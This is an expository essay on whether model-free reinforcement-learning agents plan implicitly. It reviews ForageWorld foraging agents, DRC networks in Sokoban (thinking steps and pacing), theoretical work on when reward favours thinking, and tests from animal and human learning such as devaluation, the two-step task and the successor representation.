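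The cow coefficient has a different problem. The model counts a patch as chosen only if the agent went on to eat there. If an agent visits two patches equally often but finds a cow on 80% of visits to one and 40% of visits to the other, the first will appear in the data as chosen twice as often, even though the agent has no preference. The same bias could explain why agents seemed to avoid patches where they had already eaten a lot, which Berg takes as a sign that they understood depletion. A depleted patch offers fewer meals, and so fewer recorded choices. Counting every arrival, with or without a meal, would remove this bias.

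Simmons-Edler and colleagues call the position error "uncertainty", but they computed it by comparing the agent's estimate of its position with the true position, which the agent cannot see. If agents are drawn to places where they are unsure of their location, they must be responding to some internal signal that correlates with the error. In the April 2026 article, the researchers say that the preference appeared only in some runs.

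The regression extends only 50 steps ahead of each meal, so it cannot support the same article's claim that the agent plans its returns to patches up to hundreds of steps ahead. The features do summarise hundreds of steps of history, but that is memory, not planning. Rewards so far in the future also carry little weight in training. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 300 steps away counts for about 5% of its full value.

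### The change near 20,000 iterations

The researchers also followed the agents' behaviour during training. According to Berg, agents begin by learning to sleep, then to drink and then to eat. Sleep comes first because it takes a single action. Drinking requires standing beside water and using a general-purpose action that does nothing in most other places, and eating also requires chasing a moving cow. An agent that can eat but not drink still dies of thirst, so even an important skill adds little to the return, and barely moves the reward curve, until the agent has learned the others.

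After learning to survive for a while, the agents in the main study settled into what Simmons-Edler and colleagues call a "fishing" strategy, staying near the starting point for long periods. At around 20,000 PPO iterations, several aspects of their behaviour changed abruptly. They travelled much further, both when exploring and when returning to patches, balanced food against water better, and made tools far more often. They also began to get gradually better at defending themselves against predators. The researchers interpret these changes as the agents starting to use higher-level strategy.

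The sudden change in behaviour coincided with the start of pruning. To imitate the sparse wiring of brains, the researchers pruned the network during training by removing the weights closest to zero, with a target of 90% of all weights. They list the pruning step for the standard agent as 20,000 without a unit, but Berg gives it as 20,000 epochs, where an epoch is one round of experience from all the parallel environments, or one PPO iteration.

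Pruning may have caused the change, perhaps by disrupting the agents' established behaviour. The timing could also be a coincidence, and not a very unlikely one. The researchers deliberately chose a pruning step in mid-training, after the agent had begun to perform reasonably well and before it had stopped improving. New strategies would be expected to appear at that stage anyway.

The best evidence against pruning as the cause is that unpruned agents had similar reward curves, but this is inconclusive because the paper's point is that similar reward curves can hide different behaviour. It is also suggestive that agents with a restricted field of view began to travel long distances earlier than the standard agents did. If they did so before pruning began, then pruning is not necessary for the shift, but the paper does not give their pruning step. Two simple experiments would separate the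 explanations. One is to plot the same behavioural measures for unpruned agents, and the other is to move the pruning step to 10,000 or 30,000 iterations and see whether the change moves with it. Until someone runs them, it is safer to say that the agents' behaviour changed abruptly at this point than that they discovered a new strategy on their own.

### Removing memory, vision and weapons

Simmons-Edler and colleagues ran ablations, which are experiments that remove or disable part of a system to see what depends on it. When they replaced the recurrent network with a feedforward one, the agents often got stuck walking in small circles, and they died much earlier. Shrinking the hidden state from 512 units to 64 also hurt performance, either because the agents needed more memory or because the smaller network was too weak in other ways.

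The feedforward agent's failures and the direct returns to patches out of view together make a strong case that success in ForageWorld depends on memory, but they don't show what the memory is for. A feedforward agent also trains from scratch and develops its own habits, so its failures don't show how the standard agent would behave without its memory. One could test that by erasing a trained standard agent's hidden state in the middle of an episode. If the agent then went back to walking in loops, as it does in a new arena, there would be a much stronger case that the loops serve to gather information.

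A second variant could see only the rows of tiles in front of it, as many animals do. Early in training, these agents learned faster than the standard agent, explored further from the starting point and searched more densely around each place they visited. Their final reward was close to the standard agent's. The researchers cite this as a case where similar final performance hides major differences in behaviour. The claim is plausible, but their behavioural data for these agents cover only early and middle training, so the differences might have faded by the time the rewards converged.

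In the third variant, agents could not injure predators. They moved much like the standard agents and survived about as long, which suggests that the standard agents stay alive mainly by evading predators rather than fighting them. This makes the sharp rise in tool-making harder to interpret, because the tools are a sword and a pickaxe, and if fighting contributes little to survival, the agents may gain little from making swords.

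The researchers also removed the position objective, but their accounts of how this affected behaviour differ. The paper reports little effect on how the agents moved, while Badman and colleagues found that agents with the objective explored more of the arena, and the April 2026 article says the objective induced complex, animal-like behaviour. The animal-like behaviour described so far comes from agents trained with the objective.

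### Ants, bees and mice

Simmons-Edler and colleagues compare the loops to those of real insects. They reproduce the path of an ant that walked in widening loops after experimenters moved it away from its nest, and the flights of a bee on its first three departures from the nest. Both look a lot like the agents' early paths. They compare the agents' behaviour later in the episode to that of mice in a maze, which explore widely at first and then head efficiently for places they know.

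The resemblance to insects was judged by eye, and the researchers acknowledge that it is qualitative. A stronger test would measure how fast the loops grow and the angle between successive loops, in both agents and ants, and check whether a random walk that occasionally returns home matches the ants as well as the agents do. The comparison with rodents is also loose, because it rests on a general shift from exploring to exploiting. Almost any competent forager with a memory would show that shift where food stays in roughly the same spots.

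Other work on foraging starts from a more exact prediction. According to the marginal value theorem, a classic result in ecology, a forager should leave a patch when its rate of intake there falls to the average rate for the whole environment. This gives a leaving time for each patch, which researchers can compare with what an animal or agent does. *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) made this comparison and found that model-based agents left patches in a more animal-like way than standard model-free agents. If this result holds, some animal-like foraging may be easier to learn with a world model. The theorem would need adapting for ForageWorld, where agents are rewarded for keeping food above a threshold rather than for eating as fast as possible.

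Even a close match with insects would not show whether the agents plan, because biologists disagree about whether insects do. The researchers suggest that simple control rules might lead to the same search pattern whenever a forager is uncertain and can see only its immediate surroundings.

In the April 2026 article, Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that it is very difficult to distinguish an agent that plans implicitly from one that does not "using behavior alone". An agent on its way to food may have planned the route, but it may also be deciding each step from memory or following a simple heuristic. For example, an agent could keep track of the direction of the last good patch and walk that way whenever it got hungry. It would return directly to places out of view and favour the patches it had visited most recently, without considering where a different route might lead. The researchers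 therefore base their main argument for planning on the hidden state, from which they could decode the agent's position 50 to 100 steps into the future.

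## The view that planning is a matter of how an agent behaves

Simmons-Edler and colleagues looked inside the network because they doubted that behaviour could settle whether an agent plans. Several years earlier, Guez, Mirza and colleagues at DeepMind had taken the opposite position in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). They point out that many definitions of planning require an agent to consider possible futures with a model. Those definitions describe the mechanism, explicit lookahead, but leave out its effect, foresight. Guez and colleagues consider a network that has learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly. It would make the same moves as the planner in the same positions, so it seems odd to say that one plans and the other doesn't.

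On this view, planning is a property of how an agent interacts with its environment, and it has three signs. An agent that plans should generalise to new situations, because it can work out what to do in a position it has never seen. It should learn from relatively little data, because the rules of a game are easier to learn than the right move in every position. It should also do better when it has more time to compute.

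These marks could define planning, so that any agent that has them plans, whatever happens inside it. They could instead be symptoms of lookahead, which are evidence for it only if nothing else is likely to produce them. Guez and colleagues argue for the definition, but they also conclude that their network "appears to compute its plan dynamically", which is a claim about mechanism. Their results support one of these claims much more strongly than the other.

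### Sokoban and its dead ends

Guez and colleagues ran most of their tests on Sokoban. Their levels, known as Boxoban, have four boxes on an 8-by-8 grid, and the agent has 120 steps to finish. It earns 1 for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing it off again, and earns 10 for completing the level. It also receives a small penalty at every step, which Guez and colleagues list as 0.01. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) later replicated the agent in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, using a penalty of 0.1.

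A wrong move in Sokoban can make the level unsolvable, whereas a wrong turn in an ordinary maze only adds a few steps. A box pushed into a corner can't be moved again. A box against an outer wall can slide along the wall but never leave it, so it can't reach a target unless there is one along that wall. Even pushing a box onto a target can be a mistake if the box then blocks the way to another target.

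This lowers the total reward for greedy play. With a penalty of 0.1 per step, an agent that solves a level in 30 steps collects 4 + 10 − 3 = 11. An agent that quickly places three boxes and traps the fourth collects 3 but loses 0.1 on every step until time runs out, for a total of 3 − 12 = −9.

Memorising the right move for every position is not feasible. Even without inner walls, an 8-by-8 room allows about 24 trillion arrangements of four boxes, four targets and an agent, and the inner walls in the levels add further variation.

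The levels come in three grades. The "unfiltered" set, with 900,000 training levels, contains levels as the generator produced them. To make the medium set, Guez and colleagues trained a small network, erased its memory before every move, and kept only new levels that it failed to solve in ten attempts. A larger network, with its memory intact, failed each of the 3,332 hard levels ten times.

### The DRC network

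The DRC is built from convolutional LSTMs. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network with gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of its memory it keeps. If c is the old memory and u is the proposed new content, the update is

c′ = f · c + i · u

where f is the forget gate and i is the input gate. With f = 1 and i = 0 the memory stays as it was, and with f = 0 and i = 1 the new content replaces it. The network computes the gates afresh at each update. In the convolutional version, each square of the board has its own memory, and all squares follow the same learned rule, which takes into account the square itself and its eight neighbours.

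A DRC(D, N) stacks D of these layers and runs the whole stack N times before each move. For the main agent, DRC(3,3), the new hidden state is

sₜ = g( g( g(sₜ₋₁, xₜ), xₜ), xₜ)

where xₜ is the encoded picture of the board and g is one pass through the three layers. That makes nine layer updates per move. Because each update draws only on neighbouring squares, detailed information spreads about nine squares per move, although a shortcut also sends board-wide averages and maxima to every square. The hidden state carries over to the next move, so the network can continue a computation that it has not finished.

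Guez and colleagues trained the DRC with IMPALA, a model-free method that, like PPO, uses a value function to help adjust a policy. The DRC's design includes no search tree or simulation of future moves, but it does suit the puzzle because its memory has the same layout as the board. When they replaced the convolutional LSTMs with ordinary ones, which lack this layout, the agent solved only 74% of test levels.

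### Generalisation

The table shows how many unfiltered test levels each kind of network solved after 20 million and one billion training steps. None of the networks had been trained on these levels.

| Network | Solved after 20 million steps | Solved after 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet (deep feedforward network) | 14% | 96% |
| CNN (simpler feedforward network) | 25% | 92% |
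| I2A | 21% | 84% |
| Ordinary LSTM | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | 1% | 57% |
| VIN | 12% | 56% |

I2A, ATreeC and VIN have some planning machinery built in. I2A simulates futures with a learned model, ATreeC arranges its computation as a search tree, and VIN repeats an update taken from dynamic programming, a classical planning method. The general-purpose DRC beat all three, so an agent evidently doesn't need built-in planning to do well at a puzzle that seems to require planning.

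Guez and colleagues then took agents trained on levels with four boxes and tested them on levels with more. With seven boxes, the success rate fell by only 3.5% for DRC(3,3) and by 18.5% for DRC(1,1), which has one layer and runs it once per move. Earlier work had reported a drop of 34% for I2A.

Among agents trained directly on medium levels, DRC(3,3) solved 91.5% and DRC(9,1), which runs nine different layers once each, solved 94%. DRC(9,1) also solved 80% of the hard levels in under 48 minutes of computing. An explicit tree search guided by a small DRC solved 94% of the hard levels but took ten hours.

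### Learning from fewer levels

Guez and colleagues tested data efficiency by limiting the number of different training levels. They measured the generalisation gap, the share of training levels an agent solves minus the share of test levels it solves. With 10,000 training levels, the gap was 6.5% for DRC(3,3) and 33.5% for DRC(1,1). The larger network, DRC(3,3), memorised less, although one might expect it to memorise more. Results in Boxworld, a game of keys and locked boxes, were very similar.

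The agents played the same levels repeatedly, so this experiment measures how efficiently they learned from a given number of distinct levels and gives little evidence of how much experience they needed in total. It also compares two sizes of one network design. Guez and colleagues saw a similar advantage for the larger network when they trained both to imitate an expert, without reward. The advantage may therefore come from how large convolutional networks generalise, whether or not they plan.

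### More time to compute

The extra-time test is the most distinctive of the three. Researchers give a trained agent thinking steps, extra time steps in which the network processes the same observation and the agent's actions have no effect. The weights stay fixed and the agent sees nothing new, so any improvement must come from the additional computation. For DRC(3,3), six thinking steps add 54 layer updates before the first move.

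Guez and colleagues tested five trained networks on 5,000 medium-difficulty levels, adding up to ten thinking steps at the start of each episode. The DRC networks solved about 5% more levels with the extra steps. An ordinary LSTM did not improve, but it was a much weaker player, so the comparison is limited. In the replication, Taufeeque and colleagues measured a gain of 4.7% from six thinking steps and a slight decline beyond 16.

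In levels that the agent solved only with thinking steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them. In one example, the agent without thinking steps moved the wrong box first and later blocked another box's route. With six thinking steps, it began with a different box, left the route open and finished the level. In another level, however, the extra time led the agent to place its boxes in a less efficient order.

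In *Looped Actor*, Rusch, Seyde and colleagues (2026) trained a network that repeats one block of layers until its action probabilities almost stop changing, up to 16 times. In episodes that the agent went on to solve, the average number of passes through the block rose from about 6 when one more push was needed to solve the level to more than 10 when 19 were needed. In failed episodes, there was no meaningful relationship between the number of passes and the number of pushes still needed.

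The engineers built in the stopping rule, so the agent did not learn from reward to stop and compute. The experiment shows that the network takes longer to settle on a move when the solution is further away. The extra passes help, since versions limited to 4 or 8 did substantially worse, while one that always used 16 did no better than the version with the stopping rule.

### Pacing

Guez and colleagues forced their agents to wait, but Taufeeque and colleagues found that the replicated agent often delayed without being forced to. Early in a level, it would walk in a circle without touching a box. They call any sequence of steps that begins and ends in the same state a cycle, and they counted 13,702 of them on medium levels after merging those that overlapped. Most began within the first five steps.

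A cycle returns the board to an earlier position, and each step reduces the reward by 0.1, but the agent's hidden state changes along the way. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that the agent moved in cycles to gain computing time. A network without memory could gain nothing this way, because it would finish the cycle in the same state as before.

If the agent paces to gain time, giving it extra time should make pacing unnecessary. Six thinking steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the cycles in the first five steps, and about 60% for DRC(1,1), which also paces. The researchers then intervened later in episodes. Whenever the agent was about to begin a cycle, they held it still for as many steps as the cycle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed its original path for at least 30 steps, the median solution length for an unfiltered training level. In these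 levels, the cycle mattered only because of the time it took.

Indecision could also explain these results. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two equally good routes, in which the agent took three steps to the right, came back and went left. By their definition this is a cycle, but it looks more like a change of mind than a pause. A network whose preferred route keeps changing during the first few steps would produce many such cycles. Thinking steps would remove these cycles too, because the network would settle on a route before it moved. Plans decoded from the hidden state also improved faster during cycles than at other times, which indecision would explain equally well.

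A retraining experiment separates the two explanations better. The original agent had no action for standing still, so Taufeeque and colleagues added one and trained new agents from scratch. The penalty for moving was always 0.1, while the penalty for waiting was 0.1, 0.09, 0.07 or 0.05. Agents waited more when the penalty for waiting was smaller, and the total number of steps they spent in cycles, including waits, stayed about the same. This fits the explanation that the agents need time, since wavering between two routes would give them no reason to stand still.

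An agent that expects to fail also has a reason to wait, because the penalty for waiting is 0.05 per step, half the penalty for moving. Taufeeque and colleagues knew that their agents circled until time ran out once a level had become impossible, so they left out everything after the last box placement. This should remove most of the problem. They also describe the retrained agents' performance as similar, although the share of levels solved fell from 70% to 60%, so failures rose by a third.

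The experiments are good evidence that the agent learned through reward to pace because pacing gives it time. Taufeeque and colleagues call most of the cycles deliberate, which is a little strong because they found little sign that the network represents when it is pacing. A probe trained to detect cycles from the hidden state reached an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 31.0%, compared with 12.8% for a detector that always reports a cycle.

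An agent can also gain time without pacing, because it can keep computing while it walks across the room to a box. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) compared Sokoban agents that carried their hidden state from move to move with otherwise similar agents that did not, using roughly equal computation per move. On the smallest compute budget, the agents with memory reached their best return with four layers, while those without needed eight and still did much worse. On the largest budget, the agents without memory were still improving at 16 layers. The whole board is visible in Sokoban, so memory probably helps mainly by letting the agent continue earlier computations. Being able to compute while walking may explain why the agent paces mostly at the start, before it has had any walking time to use.

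### When does reward favour thinking?

Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, study in general terms when training by reward would produce such behaviour. They define a thought as an action that changes the agent's internal state but earns no reward and does not change the environment. The agent's policy depends on the environment state s and a thought state τ. At each step, the agent either acts on the environment or thinks.

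The first proof shows that an optimal policy never thinks. If an agent thinks k times and then acts, its return is γᵏ times what it would have been if the agent had taken the same action at once. A policy that can choose any action in any state could have taken that action immediately, so thinking only delays the reward.

Thinking can still pay while the agent is learning. Let v(s, τ) be the expected return under the current policy. A standard improvement step replaces an action with a thought leading from τ to τ′ only if

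γ · v(s, τ′) > v(s, τ)

so the agent must already behave better in the new thought state, and by enough to make up for the delay. Taufeeque and colleagues used γ = 0.97. If the expected return is 5, a single thought has to raise it above 5.15, and a series of six has to raise it above 6.0. In Sokoban the six step penalties raise the bar further. Reward should therefore favour pacing in levels where a few moments of computing make a large difference, and discourage it elsewhere.

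Hanna and Corrado illustrate this with a corridor of ten squares and two thought states. The initial policy walks away from the goal in one thought state and towards it in the other. After one round of improvement, the agent learns to switch to the better thought state and then walk. After four rounds, it walks directly when near the goal but still thinks first when far away, and after ten rounds it never thinks.

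In this theory, thinking selects among abilities the agent already has. Hanna and Corrado suggest that these abilities could come from earlier training on several tasks. They trained a network to imitate an agent that wandered between two corners of a small grid, with the signal "A" or "B" marking its current destination. Next, they rewarded the network for visiting one corner and then the other. An agent that could output the signals to itself learned this task much faster than one that could not. The faster agent output "A", walked to the first corner, output "B" and walked to the second. Without the earlier training, neither version learned the task.

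The Sokoban agents had no such training. In *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning*, Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026) dispute that extra computation depends on it. They represent policies as computer programs with limited running time. Using a theorem that computers can solve more problems when they have more time, they prove that in some tasks the best policy needs a large time budget and every policy with a sufficiently smaller one does arbitrarily worse. Their result covers specially constructed tasks and does not establish that Sokoban is one of them.

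I think the two results are compatible.

Hanna and Corrado's proof that an optimal policy never thinks assumes that the policy can produce the best action immediately. A real network may be unable to compute that action in nine layer updates, in which case the best policy available to it may include some waiting. Their condition for learning to think could also hold without earlier training if the hidden state tends to improve over the first few steps.

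The two theories differ more on what should happen in long training. The benefit of extra thinking should fade if it only makes up for an unfinished policy, but persist if the network lacks the computing power to choose well in one step. Taufeeque and colleagues measured the benefit of eight thinking steps at different stages of training. Most of it appeared within the first 70 million training steps. After 200 million, it slowly shrank on medium levels and held steady on hard ones, which is roughly what one would expect if both theories were partly right. Taufeeque and colleagues explain the decline on medium levels differently, suggesting that the agent became better at judging when to take thinking time on its own.

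Ghugare and colleagues also measured when extra computation matters most. In a box-moving task similar to Sokoban, they estimated how much return an agent would lose by temporarily using one pass of its network instead of five. The loss peaked in the first half of the episode and fell towards zero as the boxes reached their places. Sokoban agents pace at the stage when, by this measure, extra computation would help most.

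### Could a good heuristic pass?

A critic can accept all these results and still deny that the agent looks ahead. The agent may instead have learned a heuristic that usually picks a sensible move without working out where the move leads.

The critic has a strong case on generalisation. The feedforward ResNet solved 96% of unfiltered levels and the simpler CNN 92%. The small DRC that Guez and colleagues used to filter the medium levels solved about 95% with its memory erased before every move. So 99% is only a few points more than networks achieve without memory of earlier steps. The medium levels are a better test, because the filter removed those that the small DRC could solve. In the replication, DRC(3,3) solved 76.6% of the medium levels and a ResNet 59.4%, both after training on unfiltered levels. The gap is much wider, but the ResNet still solved most of the levels. As with MuZero's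 policy, we cannot tell from the score whether the ResNet looks ahead.

Some heuristics take time to compute, so a heuristic could explain even the benefit of extra time. For example, a network could estimate how far each square is from the nearest target. It gives the targets a 0, and on each pass it gives every other open square 1 plus the lowest number among its neighbours. After ten passes, the numbers are correct for all squares within ten steps of a target. The agent then pushes boxes towards lower numbers and avoids corners.

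This agent would handle new levels and extra boxes, because the same rule applies everywhere. It would need few training levels, because it has little to learn. It would improve with extra passes until the numbers stopped changing, and if its memory started blank, it might learn to pace. It would do all this without ever computing what the board will look like after a push. It would fail wherever boxes get in each other's way, so the DRC must be doing something more sophisticated. But that could still be a richer heuristic of the same kind.

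Guez and colleagues could reasonably reply that the imaginary agent already plans in a modest way, because spreading distances across a board is a simple form of dynamic programming. Someone who uses the marks as a definition can accept this. But "planning" then covers agents with very different abilities, and knowing that an agent plans is little help in predicting what it will do in a situation nobody has tested.

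An agent can also plan without showing the behavioural marks of planning. MuZero plans by any definition, but when Hamrick and colleagues gave it much more search than usual, its median score fell. A test based only on gains from extra computation could therefore have failed to identify it as a planner.

The example of the perfect imitator has a similar weakness. It would be hard to deny that a network was a planner if it matched one in every possible situation, but researchers can observe only some situations. The CoinRun agents, for instance, behaved as intended until someone moved the coin. Evidence from inside the network can help decide whether the DRC looks ahead. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, for example, reports part of a learned transition model in a Sokoban network. Someone who defines planning by behaviour has to look for more revealing behaviour instead. Tests from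 animal learning, which change a task after the learner has mastered it, are an obvious place to start.

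## The view that memory and habit can imitate planning

An agent can appear to think ahead when it has only learned what to do in each situation it is likely to meet. Sceptics about implicit planning suspect that most model-free agents work this way, and that memory lets their habits cover many situations. Psychologists have had the same argument about animals for about a century. Edward Thorndike's law of effect states that an animal becomes more likely to repeat an action when reward follows it. A rat that learned only this way would know which turn to take in a maze, but not where the turn led. To show that rats know more, experimenters had to find situations where habit and knowledge of consequences would lead to different choices.

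### Latent learning, devaluation and detours

In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran rats through a maze once a day. One group found food at the end every time and gradually made fewer wrong turns. Another group found no food for the first ten days and improved much less. Food appeared on the eleventh day, and on the twelfth these rats made about as few wrong turns as the first group. Tolman called this latent learning. The rats had apparently learned the layout without reward and used it once they had a reason to. The experiment was meant to rule out the idea that animals learn only by having rewarded actions strengthened.

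Outcome devaluation tests whether an animal acts with a particular result in mind. A rat learns to press one lever for pellets of one flavour and a second lever for pellets of another. Away from the levers, the experimenters then make one flavour unattractive by pairing it with illness. When the rat returns to the levers, it should avoid the one for that flavour if it knows which pellet each lever delivers. A habit reflects only the past rewards from each lever, so a rat acting from habit should press both equally. Neither lever delivers food during the test, because tasting the pellets would let the rat learn a new habit.

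In *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) describe devaluation as the traditional gold standard for showing that an animal predicts specific outcomes. They add that animals usually pass this test early in training but can fail it after extensive practice. Deep reinforcement learning agents often train for billions of steps, so they may also come to rely on habit.

Detour tests change the route instead of the reward. Tolman and Honzik built a maze with three paths to food, and the two shorter paths shared a final stretch. Rats normally preferred the shortest path, then the middle one. When a barrier closed the shared stretch, most rats turned back and took the longest path without trying the middle one. A habit of taking the next-best path would have sent them to the middle path, so the rats seemed to know that the barrier closed both shorter paths. *Model-based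 spatial navigation in the hippocampus-ventral striatum circuit* argues that a purely model-free learner would fail such tests because it cannot adapt quickly when actions start leading to different places. But the paper concedes that a model-free system could reproduce the paper's navigation results if the system treated the current goal as part of its situation.

### The two-step task

An experimenter can usually surprise an animal with a devalued food only once. In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed a task that poses a similar problem on every trial. A person first chooses between two actions, A and B. Action A leads to state *a* 70% of the time (a common transition) and to state *b* 30% of the time (a rare one). Action B reverses these percentages. In each state the person makes a second choice, which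 may win money. The chances of winning drift slowly, so the person always has something new to learn.

The most informative trials are those where a rare transition ends in a reward. Suppose someone chooses A, lands in *b* and wins. Under the law of effect, they become more likely to choose A again because it led to a win. A planner would conclude that *b* is a good place to be and that B is the better way to get there. If the planner now puts the chance of winning at 0.7 in *b* and 0.4 in *a*, the chance of winning is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.49 after choosing A and 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.61 after choosing B, so the planner switches to B.

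Researchers look at how often people repeat their first choice. A simple habit makes people repeat it more often after any win. A planner repeats its choice after a win that followed a common transition or a loss that followed a rare one, and tends to switch otherwise. Researchers came to accept this dependence on the combination of reward and transition as the sign of model-based control.

Daw and colleagues tested 17people on about 200 trials each and found both patterns. People were more likely overall to repeat a choice after a win, but the effect of a win also depended on the transition. In a model that mixed the two strategies, the median weight was 61% on the model-free values and 39% on the model-based values.

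However, Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, showed by simulation that planning does not improve performance on this task. Akam and colleagues found the same: their best model-free learner won on 55.8% of trials and their best planner on 55.7%. Training an agent on reward alone would therefore not favour planning here. The obvious solution is to increase the reward for good choices, but that creates new problems.

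### How a habit can pass for a plan

Akam and colleagues simulated a simpler version with larger differences between good and bad choices. The agent makes only one choice per trial, and common transitions happen 80% of the time. One state gives a reward with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, and these probabilities swap every 50 trials. An agent that always chose the action most likely to lead to the better state would be rewarded on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of trials. The planner was rewarded on 64.9% of trials, and a simple model-free learner on 59.4%.

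In this version, even the simple learner showed the sign of model-based control, although its updates ignored transitions. When the learner strongly preferred an action, that action was usually correct, and the correct action produces more wins after common transitions and more losses after rare ones. These outcomes therefore tended to occur when the learner already had a strong preference and was likely to repeat its choice whatever the outcome. Adding a term for the tendency to repeat correct choices removed the false signal.

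The correction does not work for a learner with a better memory. Akam and colleagues' "reward-as-cue" agent remembers where the last trial ended and whether it won, and learns a separate habit for each of the four possibilities:

| Last trial | Next choice |
|---|---|
| Won in *a* | A |
| Lost in *a* | B |
| Won in *b* | B |
| Lost in *b* | A |

If this agent chooses A, lands in *b* by a rare transition and wins, it switches to B, as a planner would, but without working out where B leads. It learned this rule from reward over many trials, and the rule outperforms the simple model-free learners.

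It uses only the last trial, whereas a planner's choices depend on several. A further agent, called "latent-state", uses several trials to estimate which of the two states is currently more likely to give a reward, starting from even odds. If we ignore the small chance of a swap between trials, one win in *a* raises the probability that *a* is the better state to 0.8, and a second raises it to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) ≈ 0.94. The agent then follows a fixed rule, choosing A if *a* is probably better and B if *b* is. It won about as often as the planner, and its choices looked very similar, even when Akam and colleagues traced the influence of earlier trials.

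Akam and colleagues compare this to a commuter who used to plan a route to work but now just checks whether it is rush hour and takes the route that works best at that time. This is still a habit, even though it responds to an abstract fact about the world.

Fitting detailed models to 100,000 simulated trials distinguished the latent-state agent from the planner, but real experiments have far less data. The original human results are fairly safe from the objection that latent states could imitate planning, because people did only about 200 trials and knew how the task worked in advance. The objection is harder to rule out in animals because they need long training. Miranda, Butler and colleagues acknowledge in *Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning across prefrontal cortex* that extensive training may have let their monkeys use latent states.

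One remedy is to reverse the transitions from time to time, so that A starts to lead mostly to *b* and a win in *a* is no longer a reliable reason to choose A. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* used such a task with mice. Reversals make imitation harder but not impossible. Either state may be the better one, and the transitions may be normal or reversed, which gives four situations. An agent that could identify all four could still manage without planning by storing one action for each.

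### A model-free network that behaves like a planner

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, gave a similar two-step task to a recurrent network with 48 LSTM units. At each step the network received its current observation, last action and last reward. They trained it with a model-free method similar to PPO for 10,000 episodes of 100 trials. The transition probabilities were always 80% and 20%. One state gave a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and these two reward probabilities had a 2.5% chance of swapping on each trial.

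The researchers then froze the weights and tested the network on 300 more episodes. It showed the full model-based pattern, without the mixture seen in people. Since the weights could not change, it must have adapted to each win or loss through its hidden state. Wang and colleagues call this meta-reinforcement learning, in which a slow learning algorithm adjusts the weights until the network's activity carries out a second, faster learning algorithm.

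Those who believe in implicit planning can point out that the trained network's choices and reward predictions took transitions into account, although nothing in the training method represented them. Wang and colleagues compared the network's prediction errors (the differences between expected and actual reward) with those of a planning algorithm and found an r² of 0.89. The part of a model-free learner's errors that the planner did not share explained almost none of the variation in the network's errors. Several past trials also influenced the network's choices, which rules out the reward-as-cue habit.

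But this evidence does not rule out the latent-state habit, which also draws on several trials. The planning algorithm in the comparison kept track of which state was better, so a network that did the same and had memorised the expected reward for each case should produce similar prediction errors. The network also had a million trials to learn a fixed rule, and the transitions never changed. In an earlier paper on the same approach, *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), the researchers suspected that their network was a model-free system with a suitable representation of the task.

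Ji-An and Mattar (2022), in *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, tested this view on their own recurrent networks. Of the several models they fitted to the networks' choice probabilities, the planning and latent-state models fitted best overall, but only the latent-state model matched the probabilities from trial to trial, and the match improved with training. This is a conference abstract about one small task, but it supports the sceptical view, and the effect of training is what one would expect if practice turns choices into habits.

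The remaining disagreement is partly about the definition of "world model". Akam and colleagues call the latent-state representation a form of world model because it captures a hidden fact about the environment. But it contains no information about where A or B leads, so it cannot be used to predict the effects of an action. Under a stricter definition that requires such predictions, the agent has no world model and does not plan.

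Other results in *Learning to reinforcement learn* have the same ambiguity. In one task, nine of ten options paid 1 and the other, randomly placed, paid 5. An eleventh option paid 0.55 on average, but the exact amount revealed where the 5 was. The trained network always took the eleventh option first and then collected 5 on each of the four remaining steps. It needed only two habits to do this, because the informative option was in the same place in every episode. It could start with the eleventh option and then pick the one that its payment indicated. These habits look like foresight because the network gave up an expected 1.4 on the first step to get information.

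### The successor representation

There is also a middle position between stored values and planning. An agent can store which states it expects to visit, without storing a step-by-step model. This is called the successor representation. For each state s, the agent keeps a list of numbers M(s, s′), the expected number of future visits to each state s′, with later visits counting for less. As *Accounting for multiscale processing in adaptive real-world decision-making via the hippocampus* explains, multiplying these by the reward R(s′) in each state gives the value:

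V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′)

The agent can learn M much as a model-free agent learns values. After moving from s to s′, it adjusts its expectations for s to agree better with what it now expects from s′. In *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) use this idea to show how behaviour that seems to require a model could be built on ordinary model-free learning.

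A small maze shows the difference. At the start, an agent can go left or right. Going left takes it through corridor L to room X, which gives a reward of 10. Going right takes it through corridor R to room Y, which gives 4. To keep the numbers simple, there is no discounting. Three agents have all learned to go left:

- The cached-value learner stores "left is worth 10, right is worth 4".
- The successor learner stores "left means one visit to X, right means one visit to Y", along with the rewards in the two rooms.
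- The planner stores each step separately: left leads to L, L leads to X, and so on, along with the rewards.

First, the experimenter changes the reward in X to 1 and places each agent directly in the rooms, so it discovers the change without making the choice at the start. The cached-value learner still has 10 stored for left and goes left. The successor learner multiplies one expected visit to X by the new reward, gets 1 for left and 4 for right, and goes right. The planner follows the steps to X and Y, gets the same numbers, and also goes right.

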